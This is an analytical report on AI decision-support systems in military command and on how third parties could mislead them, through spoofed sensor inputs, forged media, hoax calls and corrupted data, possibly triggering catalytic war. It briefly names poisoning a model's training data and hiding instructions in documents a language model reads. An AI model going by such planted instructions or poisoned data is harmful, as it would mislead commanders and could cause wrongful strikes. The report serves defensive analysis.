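# Safety requirements for AI in military command, and how to protect command systems from third-party interference

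## How AI is used in military command, and what system safety means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort and interpret sensor data and to present options to commanders. Software that turns data into assessments or proposed actions for a human who decides is called a decision-support system. US officials say that one such system helped American forces strike some 13,000 targets in Iran in 2026. Anyone who can mislead the software may also be able to mislead the commander. Besides the enemy, a state, group or individual outside the confrontation could plant false evidence, corrupt the software or cut it off, causing a wrong strike or a war that neither side wanted. Safety requirements are the conditions that the software, staff, procedures and commanders must together meet to prevent such outcomes, whether accidental or deliberate.

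Command and control is the exercise of authority over forces by a commander designated for a mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) describes it as how the US Department of Defense makes operational decisions. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) defines a command system as including people, buildings, communications and procedures as well as equipment. It also divides a commander's work into a cycle: understand the situation, visualise an end state and a way to reach it, decide, and direct forces through plans and orders. So far, militaries have used AI mostly to help understand the situation, and more recently to draft options.

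### From sensor to order

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and targeting, is the clearest example of what happens to drone footage of, say, a missile launcher under some trees. The data company Palantir builds the system, which grew out of Project Maven, a programme that began in 2017 to help analysts who could not keep up with drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains in detail how the system works.

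The chain starts with a sensor. The drone's camera turns light into video, just as a radar turns echoes into tracks and a listening post turns radio traffic into intercepts. Any sensor errors carry through to every later step.

The video then enters a common data store, along with satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, documents and older records of where things are located. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version of Maven from 179 sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. Software now collects and aligns the data, which people used to do by hand. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

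Computer-vision models, which are trained to recognise objects in pictures, then search the video and draw a yellow box around the launcher. A human analyst is supposed to confirm or reject the label. Analysts can also use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to ask about these detections in ordinary language. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help interpret what an adversary intends. Interpretations of intent deserve more suspicion than object labels. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. A model can be trained to recognise launchers from many pictures of them, but there is no comparable set of examples for intentions.

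The user then selects the launcher on the screen, and a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, decides. AI has no formal part in this decision, though it has assembled most of what the person deciding can see. Whether that person's approval is much of a safeguard is disputed. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that this approval may not be enough.

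In the last step, the user issues the order from the same screen and watches the result through the same sensor feeds, so the outcome of one strike becomes data for the next decision. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that the work had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. In September he put the number of systems that Maven had replaced at "six, eight, ten" (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The manual transfers were slow and surely introduced mistakes, but each also gave somebody a chance to notice that the picture and the record did not match.

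### Maven at war

The official figures come mainly from Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, his testimony to a House subcommittee on 14 May. He said Maven had over 50,000 users, from operators in the field up to the President. He credited it and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that Stanley said in September that this had taken 38 days. That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. Because many staffs shared the work, the rate is only a rough guide to how long anyone could have spent on a single target.

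Stanley made two separate claims about speed. He said the systems compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and cut the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region from weeks to hours. He defined neither interval, but they probably cover different parts of the process, perhaps the handling of one target in the first case and the coordination of a whole region's strikes in the second. Stanley runs the programme, and his figures measure its volume and pace. He gave no rate of wrongly identified targets, which a safety engineer would ask for first.

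Even the number of users is uncertain, though it is clearly rising. Stanley gave a figure of 50,000 in May and claimed fourfold growth. James Mazol, another senior Pentagon official, said at the conference Harper covered that there had already been about 50,000 users in January and that there were by then more than 100,000. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

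The software changes while people rely on it. Until 2026 Maven's language models came from Anthropic. After a dispute over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon moved the work to other suppliers within months. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, comparing how Maven users liked ChatGPT and Grok. Michael also conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake. The organisation changes too. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that Stanley's office became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026 and that in November Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directed the Maven programme. This matters because when the model supplier changes, somebody has to decide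 whether the old test results still hold, and users need to know who that is.

### Agent Network, and the line between advice and action

Agent Network goes further than Maven's ranked lists by using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little instruction along the way. The Pentagon, which also calls itself the Department of War, announced the project in June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the results into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. The agents are not allowed to select or strike targets autonomously. The department promised rigorous testing during development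 and fielding, so the announcement is evidence of the system's purpose but hardly of how well it works. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

The prohibition limits Agent Network to giving advice, which a person can refuse. In automatic action, the software's output directly triggers an event, such as firing a weapon or changing a unit's alert status. The distinction is sound but coarser than it looks, because an advisory system also does much of its internal work automatically. An agent that scans thousands of reports and presents three options has discarded the rest without an officer approving each omission. A commander with full authority over a strike may therefore have no practical control over what appears on the screen.

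### What is known of other countries

Public information about how militaries outside the United States use AI is incomplete. Israel's army has acknowledged using a system called Gospel, which proposes sites to strike. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that the army used another system, Lavender, to mark individuals as suspected militants. The army disputed that account and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

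The evidence on China and Russia is better for nuclear command than for ordinary operations. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe a vast Russian network from the Cold War that links hundreds of nodes under one decision-maker. China's system is simpler and has little old hardware to refit, so China can install modern technology quickly. These facts don't establish what AI either country uses today. Claims about how an American system would interact with a Chinese or Russian one in a crisis therefore depend on guesses about the Chinese or Russian system.

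### Nuclear command is a separate case

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of systems a state uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces. The American version has about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It must detect an attack, let the President confer with advisers, carry orders to bombers, submarines and missile silos, and prevent any use of nuclear weapons that the President has not authorised. Unlike ordinary command, which can recover from losing a headquarters for a day, NC3 must work at all times, including during and after a nuclear attack. In some scenarios the President has to decide within minutes. The warning network therefore draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites,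 before it reports whether an attack is under way.

US policy keeps a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, and Congress stated in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying them out. Specialists disagree about how far AI has already entered NC3. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once led Project Maven, saw no evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into NC3. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had judged it highly likely that integration was under way, based on indirect evidence. The head of US Strategic Command had called AI central to modernising NC3, and AI companies were working with the agency that looks after American warheads and with its laboratories. The Strategic Command statement is the stronger evidence, because research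 at a weapons laboratory is very different from using AI in a warning centre.

This disagreement matters less for outside interference than it seems, because both sides accept that AI can affect nuclear decisions indirectly. Many American systems serve both nuclear and conventional missions, which Saltini and colleagues call entanglement. Shanahan adds that ordinary tools such as Maven's image recognition shape the assessments that nuclear decision-makers eventually read, perhaps without knowing that AI was involved. A rule that keeps AI away from the launch order does not address false beliefs that form earlier in a conventional headquarters.

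### Safety, reliability and security

System safety is the engineering discipline of preventing losses by controlling hazards across a whole system, including its people and organisation. A loss is an outcome that the people responsible consider unacceptable, such as civilian deaths or an unintended war. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are unfavourable. A safety constraint is a condition the system must meet to prevent a hazard.

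In the case of the launcher, the loss would be a strike on something that is not a launcher. The hazard is a target on the approved list that no current evidence supports. This is a hazard even when the target happens to be genuine, because the list is then correct only by luck. A matching constraint would be that no target stays on the list unless someone has checked it against recent evidence from a source other than the one that first reported it. This constraint applies to the whole chain, so improving the image-recognition model alone could not satisfy it. Engineers have methods for deriving such constraints systematically.

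Reliability is different from safety. A reliable component always does what its designers specified, but a system made of reliable components can still kill the wrong people. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The site had changed but the military intelligence record had not been updated, according to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and a UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, and the part AI played remained unresolved. If the reports are right, though, every component may have worked as built: the database returned the record it held, the software ranked what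 it received, and the weapon flew to the coordinates. The hazard was the mismatch between the record and the site, which nobody was held responsible for correcting. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). More checking is the right kind of remedy, provided that the AI used to verify intelligence does not rely on the same outdated record as the AI that recommends targets.

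Security, as most computer departments use the term, means keeping unauthorised people from reading, changing or blocking a system. It is also not enough to make a system safe. Shanahan warns that adversaries could fabricate audio or video of a leader making a statement in a crisis. Suppose that someone posts such a recording online, and a command system that monitors public media collects it, transcribes it correctly and lists it among signs of an imminent attack. The forger has misled the commander without stealing a password or altering any code, so the security logs show nothing wrong. Good security remains necessary, because an intruder who can rewrite the data store can mislead the commander without a forged recording. But a security team that checks only for unauthorised access will miss deception that doesn't require it.

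### The third actor

Military planners have always expected the enemy to deceive them, but a third actor can also interfere with the command system of one or both sides. A third actor is a state, group or person outside the confrontation. It is defined by that position because its techniques may be the same as the enemy's.

Interference by a third party differs from interference by an ordinary enemy in two ways. First, an enemy usually wants the opposing command system to be slow, blind or wrong in the enemy's favour, and has reason not to provoke an attack on itself. A third party may want the system to work very well from a false premise and produce a fast, confident strike on somebody else. Second, each side in a confrontation already suspects the other of anything hostile that happens, including a third party's actions. At the extreme, the result is catalytic war, in which an outsider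 deliberately sets off a war between two states.

The Iran campaign offers an example of ordinary enemy action for comparison. In its first days, Iranian drones and missiles hit commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which Stanley took as an attempt to attack the computing power behind American AI. Both the attacker and the motive were clear. If a covert intrusion from a country outside the war had shut down the same data centres, Washington would very likely still have blamed Tehran.

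An outsider has three routes into the chain from sensor to order. One is to supply false inputs, such as a fake signal, a dummy vehicle or a forged recording, either at the sensor or through any outside source that feeds the data store. The equipment can then work correctly and still produce a false report. Each added source gives outsiders another way to do this. Stanley told Congress that his teams had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours, which leaves little time to check who else can write to a feed.

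An attacker can corrupt software or data by altering stored records, tampering with a model's training data, or hiding instructions in a document that a language model will read. The system can then produce an inaccurate description of a real situation.

Disruption makes the system unavailable through jamming, intrusion or physical damage. People in a crisis draw conclusions from such an outage, even though it gives them no false information directly. The Congressional Research Service notes that US defence officials have said an attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) assets would be highly escalatory in a conflict. Because many of these assets also serve conventional forces, an outsider who blinded a satellite for a limited purpose could raise fears of a nuclear first strike.

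## How a third actor can set two states against each other

During the Cold War, strategists coined the term "catalytic war" for a war between two states that a third party sets off. They feared that a government with a few nuclear weapons would start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and come through unharmed, as a chemical catalyst starts a reaction without being changed by it. Today the third party could also be people with no weapons.

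### The Cold War version

In an essay on the hazards of the arms race, the American strategist Herman Kahn (1960) listed five ways a nuclear war might begin, roughly in order of likelihood. He put catalytic war, in which a third actor sets two states against each other, last, after accident, brinkmanship, calculation and escalation. In the version people usually discussed, a country ranked third or lower in the world arranges for the top two to destroy each other so that it moves up two places. Kahn doubted this would happen because the plotter would run an enormous risk, and because the superpowers would probably build slow-reacting systems "with a lot of stops in them" before any decision for all-out war.

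Kahn worried more about a desperate country than an ambitious one. A state that is losing a war may decide that only a bigger war can save it. He imagined India losing to China and ready to try anything that would bring an American strike on China and the Soviet Union. He also imagined a manoeuvre that requires no forgery, in which China tells Moscow that it will attack the United States the next day and that the Americans will hit the Soviet Union whatever Moscow does.

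Kahn was willing to extend the term "catalytic war" to any use of military or diplomatic power that draws larger nations into a conflict, which would make the First World War a catalytic war set off by Serbia and Austria. This definition covers much of ordinary alliance politics and is little help to anyone designing a warning system. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962), a journal article published soon afterward, is devoted to the narrow sense of the term, a deliberate act by an outsider.

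"Accidents do not cause war," Thomas Schelling wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). "Decisions cause war." A false alarm or an outsider's trick matters only if it leads a government to strike. A government will strike on doubtful evidence only if it thinks that going first brings a large advantage or that going second would be ruinous. If it can safely wait an hour, it can spend that hour checking the evidence. The outsider's power therefore depends on how vulnerable the victims' forces are, as well as on how good the trick is.

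### Johnson's restatement

*‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) revived an idea that Johnson says many considered unworkable. Cold War writers had pictured the outsider as a nuclear-armed government. Johnson's main change was to argue that a non-state group could use catalysis to exploit somebody else's arsenal, as an alternative to acquiring a nuclear weapon or building a "dirty bomb". Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of Johnson's later book on the subject, notes that this adds every state or group with offensive AI to a problem that used to involve only nuclear powers.

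In a summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson also described a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which the outsider targets both states and convinces each that the other is responsible. This is harder to undo than deceiving one side, because a rival that hasn't seen false evidence is calm and can give an honest answer. When both governments have seen it, each has what looks like proof of the other's hostility and takes the other's denial for a lie.

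Johnson's false-flag scenario involves a non-state group (Party A) and two nuclear-armed rivals (State B and State C). It has six steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

Party A begins by targeting both countries with manipulated data, floods of social media posts or spoofed signals (false signals that a receiver takes for real). A must be able to reach something both governments watch, which is easy for social media and hard for a warning radar.

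The operation works only if nobody traces it to A before a leader decides how to respond. A leader may have to decide that night, while investigators may need three weeks to identify A.

Each government then blames the other. This can happen only if the two are already in a dispute and both fail to consider that an outsider might be responsible. Johnson thinks they would fail to consider it, because leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst and so take less care over attribution.

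The weakest step in this scenario is State B's conclusion that C is about to attack. Governments routinely tolerate hostile cyber operations without expecting missiles to follow, so B would need some reason to read this one as preparation for a strike. It might have one if its warning satellites were blinded, but a burst of fake posts would hardly be enough on its own.

Under Schelling's condition, B strikes first only if it believes that it will lose its forces or its leadership if it waits. A state that trusts its submarines to survive has much less reason to believe this.

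C retaliates against what it sees as unprovoked aggression. This last step requires almost no assumptions, because by now the attack on C is real.

If each of the first five steps had a 50% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole chain would succeed about once in 32 attempts. These odds are invented, but they suggest that a defender needs to stop only one step. They also suggest that the resources each attempt takes matter a great deal, because they limit how often a plotter can try. A single attempt would probably fail, but a plotter who could try every week would probably succeed eventually.

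In another of Johnson's scenarios, a third actor fills social media and crowdsourced mapping sites with false satellite images and location data that show State A's mobile missile launchers on the move. State B cannot verify the material, but its military presses for a response, and State B strikes. Johnson allows that the strike might be averted if software exposed the forgery in time or if State A used a back channel to reassure its rival. In the third scenario, a state hires hackers to forge a video of a rival's commanders plotting a first strike and leak it into the intended victim's AI-assisted intelligence system. Only this scenario depends on the victim's own use of AI. The system collects the forgery, and an officer sees it as intelligence instead of a video from the internet.

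*AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2022) presents a fictional timeline in which the US and China both use decision-support software. A Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese drone vessel at 06:30, and deepfakes and false-flag operations worsen the crisis. At 07:20 the American system recommends a show of force, and the US sends a bomber. The Chinese system detects a surge in American military communications, raises its estimate of the likelihood of an American attack, and by 07:45 advises a limited strike on US bases. At 07:55 the American system recommends a nuclear strike. People authorise every step of the sequence, which takes less than an hour and a half.

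Kahn described the same spiral in 1960. One side takes a precaution, the other reads it as aggression and takes a precaution of its own, and the first side sees this as confirmation that its precaution was needed. Johnson's version runs faster because each side has software that watches for precautions and proposes responses. His version is fictional and is evidence of a mechanism but not of how often it would operate, and the real incidents are less dramatic but more informative.

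### The telephone call of November 2008

On 26 November 2008, ten gunmen attacked Mumbai and killed about 170 people. India blamed militants based in Pakistan. On 28 November, while the attack was still going on, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. The caller threatened military action unless Pakistan moved against the attackers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax-call claim*. Zardari put the air force on high alert. A Reuters report carried by RFE/RL described 24 hours on "highest alert", with the military watching for any sign of Indian aggression. It cited a diplomat with knowledge of the calls who confirmed the story.

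The caller also tried to reach Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State. American officials made their checks and did not put him through.

More than a week after a stranger deceived Pakistan's president by phone, the two governments still disagreed about what had happened and were accusing each other of bad faith. Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, said the call had come from "a verified official phone number" of India's foreign ministry. Indian officials replied that somebody could have faked the number. Mukherjee denied making the call. He said that he had first heard of it from third countries and that Pakistan was leaking the story to distract attention from Mumbai.

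A year later Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that had broken the story, cited unnamed investigators who identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh. They said Sheikh, a militant, was in jail in the Pakistani city of Hyderabad and had a secret mobile phone with a British SIM card. By their account, he first rang Mukherjee's office and claimed to be the president of Pakistan. The operator started verification and told him that the minister would get in touch. Sheikh then rang Zardari and the army chief, General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani. If this account is right, Sheikh attempted a double-sided catalytic attack more than a decade before Johnson named it.

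The investigators also concluded that the disputed number came from a call the Indian ministry made to check on the man who had claimed to be Zardari. India was right to check, but doing so may have given Pakistan the best evidence that the threat was genuine.

The hoax and the alert are well supported, but the evidence that Sheikh was the caller is weaker. Although a prisons official confirmed on the record that phones and SIM cards had turned up in Sheikh's possession at Hyderabad, the army's spokesman found the report that Sheikh had reached Kayani unbelievable. The dates are also hard to reconcile. Investigators said that they had their findings within hours and that intelligence agencies raided the jail on 29 November, yet Rehman was still citing the ministry's number about a week later. Either nobody had told her or the government preferred the earlier story.

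The unidentified caller used no AI and did not break into any military system. He needed only a telephone and good timing to make a nuclear power's air force react. Islamabad and Washington responded differently that night because only one of them checked who was on the line before connecting the call, not because their intelligence services were very different.

### A false story in 2016

In 2016, a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. According to the Modern War Institute summary, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was also a nuclear-armed state. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious.

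This case is weaker than the telephone call, because a tweet is much less serious than an alert and the website may only have wanted readers. But the man who replied had diplomats and intelligence officers he could consult, and he still replied publicly to a web page. Pakistan and Israel have no diplomatic relations, so there was no embassy he could call to check the story.

### What planted alarms do to real ones

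A third actor can also do harm without anyone believing the deception, because the possibility of forgery makes every alarm weaker evidence of a real attack. To illustrate, suppose that in one hour of a crisis the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000, that the warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and that in an hour without an attack it raises an accidental false alarm 1 time in 10,000. These figures are invented, and real ones don't exist. Kahn remarked that nobody could realistically estimate even the probability of accidental war.

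Now imagine a million such hours. About 100 of them contain a real attack, and the system detects 99. The other 999,900 hours produce about 100 accidental alarms. Of 199 alarms in all, 99 are right, so an officer who hears one should put the chance of a real attack at about half. As a formula:

P(attack given alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.50

A third actor who plants evidence that sets off the alarm in 1 hour out of 1,000 would cause about 1,000 more false alarms in the million hours. The 99 correct alarms would then make up 8 per cent of the roughly 1,200 total.

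| Assumptions for a million crisis hours | Attacks detected | Accidental alarms | Planted alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No third actor | 99 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Third actor succeeds in 1 hour in 1,000 | 99 | 100 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Third actor succeeds in 1 hour in 10,000 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 33% |
| Third actor succeeds in 1 hour in 1,000, and a real attack is 100 times likelier | 9,900 | 99 | 990 | 90% |

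The detection rate and the accidental error rate are the same in both rows, so an engineer who tested the equipment would find nothing wrong with it. In the second row, the alarm has lost most of its value as evidence because of somebody outside the system.

The last row shows why a forger would wait for a crisis. If war really is 100 times more likely, the alarm is credible despite the risk of forgery. But a leader who wrongly thinks war is that likely will place 90 per cent confidence in an alarm that deserves only 8 per cent. Zardari took the hoax call two days into the Mumbai attack, and he might have dismissed it at a calmer time.

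A government that ignores alarms with only an 8 per cent chance of being real also ignores the 99 in 100 real attacks that the system detects. Suppose instead that it adds a second check and acts only when a confirmed alarm is at least as likely to be true as false. The check must then reject about 92 per cent of the false alarms. If it also fails to confirm 10 per cent of the real attacks that the system detected, which seems optimistic for a check made in minutes, the number of missed attacks rises from 1 in 100 to about 11 in 100. These figures assume that the check works as well on forgeries as on accidents. A procedure that catches radar glitches may pass a forgery designed to satisfy it, which is one reason why engineers want sensors that are independent of each other.

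Schelling described the same dilemma in terms of a state's forces. A state that can launch within 15 minutes of a warning may start a war by mistake if it launches and lose its ability to retaliate if it doesn't. He favoured spending on forces that could survive an attack, such as submarines and hardened silos, so that a state could safely discount a doubtful warning. An 8 per cent alarm gives a state with such forces reason to investigate, but it may give a state without them reason to launch.

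### Is it plausible?

Kahn's ambitious power would have little reason to provoke a nuclear war, because it would have to live in the world afterwards. This supports the objection that few outsiders have both the skill to deceive a nuclear state and a reason to do it, but the objection is weaker for a country that is already losing, a group with apocalyptic beliefs, or hackers who are paid by the job. Many people might also want a crisis without wanting a war. According to Dawn, for example, Sheikh wanted to heighten tension between India and Pakistan. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, counted being provoked into war by a third party as a danger "whether that party intends the result or not".

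Johnson thought in 2021 that less sophisticated non-state groups probably lacked the skill to attack early-warning satellites and radars, though he expected AI to reduce the skill needed. The skill needed has been falling. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and no company can refuse the user's requests or close their account. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that such models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight models*). In July the UK's AI Security Institute had measured a lag of four to seven months for recent open models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Later in October Epoch AI reported that an open model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks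 for about $1,000 each.

These results are evidence about the less protected parts of the system, such as an analyst's office computer, a contractor, or a company that sells data to the headquarters. They don't show that a small group can now enter a nuclear command network, because a warning radar is a very different target from a browser. The most direct effect is on the number of attempts. A skilled team that could once try one such route can now try many, which raises the chance that the one-in-32 chain above succeeds at least once.

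A stronger objection is that leaders wait and verify. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) argues that no political leader would surrender a nuclear decision to a machine or blindly follow its advice, and that this is why Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed so easily in 2024 to keep AI out of launch decisions. He is probably right, but a leader can also exercise personal judgement on false information, and Singer grants that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. He also expects leaders to have less time to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response. They traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and he argues that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons cut this to under ten because they get much closer before radar detects them.

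The 2008 case supports both sides. Pakistan's leaders waited, raising the alert and consulting each other without attacking, but India could have seen the alert and misread it. Kahn's confidence rested on slow systems with many pauses, and in conventional targeting the armed forces have been removing pauses, as Maven did by eliminating the manual transfers. Nuclear command has kept far more of them, so the argument from delay is much stronger for a nuclear launch than for the conventional strike that might precede one.

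No catalytic nuclear war has occurred either, but this offers only some reassurance. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, or for 77 years. If the chance of a catalytic nuclear war had been 1 per cent in each of those years, the probability of seeing none would still be 46 per cent. The record is strong evidence only against risks of about 4 per cent a year or more. Kahn thought even a 1 per cent annual risk of accidental war would be unsatisfactory, because nobody could let it continue indefinitely. Nearly all of those 77 years also came before anyone could forge a convincing video on a laptop.

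Johnson calls AI a double-edged sword because it may also help the defence. Software can detect odd behaviour in a network or traces of manipulation in an image, and a forger must beat every such tool that the target uses. But a forgery only needs to hold for an hour, and within that hour the detector has to be right and the target has to believe it. Getting the target to believe it is harder. Johnson cites research in which people's existing views, more than their gullibility, determined whether they accepted a fake, so even an easily debunked one could succeed. Detectors can also label a genuine warning as fake, which does the same damage as a commander discounting it.

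Together, the objections make a full catalytic nuclear war unlikely in any given year, and Kahn's low ranking still looks reasonable. They are much weaker reasons to think a catalytic crisis unlikely, in which an outsider causes an alert, a mobilisation or a conventional strike. Something of that kind very probably happened in 2008, using just one telephone. Such crises will probably become more frequent as forgery and intrusion get cheaper, and each one could escalate into nuclear war.

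### Asking the other side

A government unsure whether an alarm is real can ask its rival about it. In 1960 Schelling proposed that Washington and Moscow prepare for this by deciding who would contact whom, working out how each could reassure the other after a false alarm, and stationing observers where they could look at a site within hours and report home through "authentic channels". Three years later the two governments agreed on a hotline, which began as a teleprinter link.

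Contact between the two states is especially useful against a third actor, because the rival knows whether it did what it is accused of, and the forger can't change that. The hotline can also help after the deception has failed. If both states have gone on alert, either would be exposed by standing down alone, so Schelling recommended that they think beforehand about a schedule for standing down together.

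But a third party can also fake a hotline call, as the Hyderabad caller in effect did. Software can now imitate a minister's voice, so recognising the voice proves little. The two ends have to authenticate each other with something an outsider lacks. They can use dedicated equipment, codes exchanged beforehand, or a rule that the person receiving a call hangs up and rings back on a number already on file. Regular test messages keep the operators familiar with the procedure.

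The events of 2008 also suggest that a state should tell its rival when a check fails. By Dawn's account, an Indian operator spoke to the impostor before he reached Zardari. If Delhi had sent Islamabad an authenticated message that somebody was impersonating Zardari, his staff would have had good reason to doubt a call from someone claiming to be Mukherjee. A state usually records a failed check in its own security log, but in a crisis between rivals the failure is a warning that a third actor is at work, and the other side needs that warning at least as much.

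Authentication proves who is speaking, but not that the speaker is honest. A state planning a surprise attack would also deny it over the hotline. Contact therefore works best when the rival can support its denial at little risk to itself. Mukherjee could easily deny having made a call, and third countries could vouch for him. In Johnson's scenario of false launcher movements, the accused state could prove its innocence only by revealing where its launchers were, which it keeps secret to protect them from attack. Schelling saw the same difficulty with observers, who might reassure a rival but also help it aim its weapons.

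### Leaving each other's nuclear command alone

Some specialists have proposed that states promise not to use cyber weapons against each other's NC3. Johnson rightly objects that such a ban would do little to stop non-state groups or state-sponsored hackers, and a third actor would not be a party to it.

The promise could still help with attribution. At present, a government that finds an intruder in its warning network has an obvious suspect in its rival. If both states had kept out of each other's networks for years, and each had reason to believe the other had done so, a government that found an intruder would have more reason to suspect an outsider. That belief would be hard to justify, because neither side can inspect the other's cyber units, and an intruder who has come only to read looks much like one preparing an attack. A ban that permitted spying would leave this ambiguity in place,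 and a stricter one would require intelligence agencies to give up something they value. Entanglement adds another problem, because a state that promised to spare every satellite and cable with a nuclear role would also have to spare much of its rival's conventional command.

Informal restraint may be easier to establish than a treaty. Schelling observed in 1960 that the United States and the Soviet Union did not jam each other's military communications or harass each other's strategic forces, though no written agreement prohibited it. Each abstained because it expected the other to do the same. He thought such understandings lasted best when the limit was simple. A rule against any intrusion that affects nuclear warning is simpler than a list of permitted intrusions.

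### Why a rival's sound warning system is worth having

State C benefits if its enemy, State B, is hard to fool, because C is hit by the missiles if a third actor deceives B into striking. In the calculation above, B gets about 1,100 false alarms in a million crisis hours if the third actor succeeds in 1 hour in 1,000. If B's defences cut that success rate to 1 hour in 10,000, the number falls to about 200. C then spends nothing but has to rely on B's leaders staying calm on about 900 fewer occasions.

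Making a state harder to deceive also reassures its rival. Schelling argued that if the Russians knew that the Americans could safely wait and check an ambiguous warning, they would be less afraid of a panicked American attack, and so have less reason to strike early themselves. Similarly, a state that believes its rival is easy to fool must worry, in every crisis, about what the rival has just been led to believe. None of this requires goodwill, and Schelling thought both sides would see their common interest more easily if they admitted that they did not trust each other.

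Armed forces have a reason to resist the argument, because they also want to deceive the enemy in wartime. Singer reports that recent Chinese war games have practised how to "break intelligence", with AI systems on each side distorting what the other perceives. A general who plans to exploit a weakness in a rival's command system during a war will not want to report it. But he can't ensure that only his forces use it. An outsider could exploit the same weakness in peacetime to frighten the rival, which would then suspect the general's country.

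Rivals could still cooperate in narrower ways without giving up much that is useful in battle. They could authenticate their crisis channels, warn each other about impostors and forgeries, and agree on whom to call when nuclear warning equipment fails for no known reason. They could also keep using conventional deception, such as dummy tanks and false ship tracks. Systems used for both conventional operations and nuclear warning are harder to deal with, because a trick meant for the conventional battle could reach the officers who watch for a nuclear attack.

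## Spoofed tracks, decoys and fabricated images

A false input can mislead a commander even when nobody has broken into the system and the software works as designed. It may be a false report of a ship's identity and position, a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal, an object made to fool a camera or radar, or a forged image, recording or report. Defences exist against all of these, but a forger who knows a defence's limits can often evade it.

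### Ships that were somewhere else

Large ships must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed so that other ships can avoid it. Shore stations and satellites also pick up the broadcasts, and companies sell the resulting tracks. Each message includes a number that identifies the ship, but the protocol has no way to check it. Anyone with a suitable radio can transmit under any ship's number, as Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues explain in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026).

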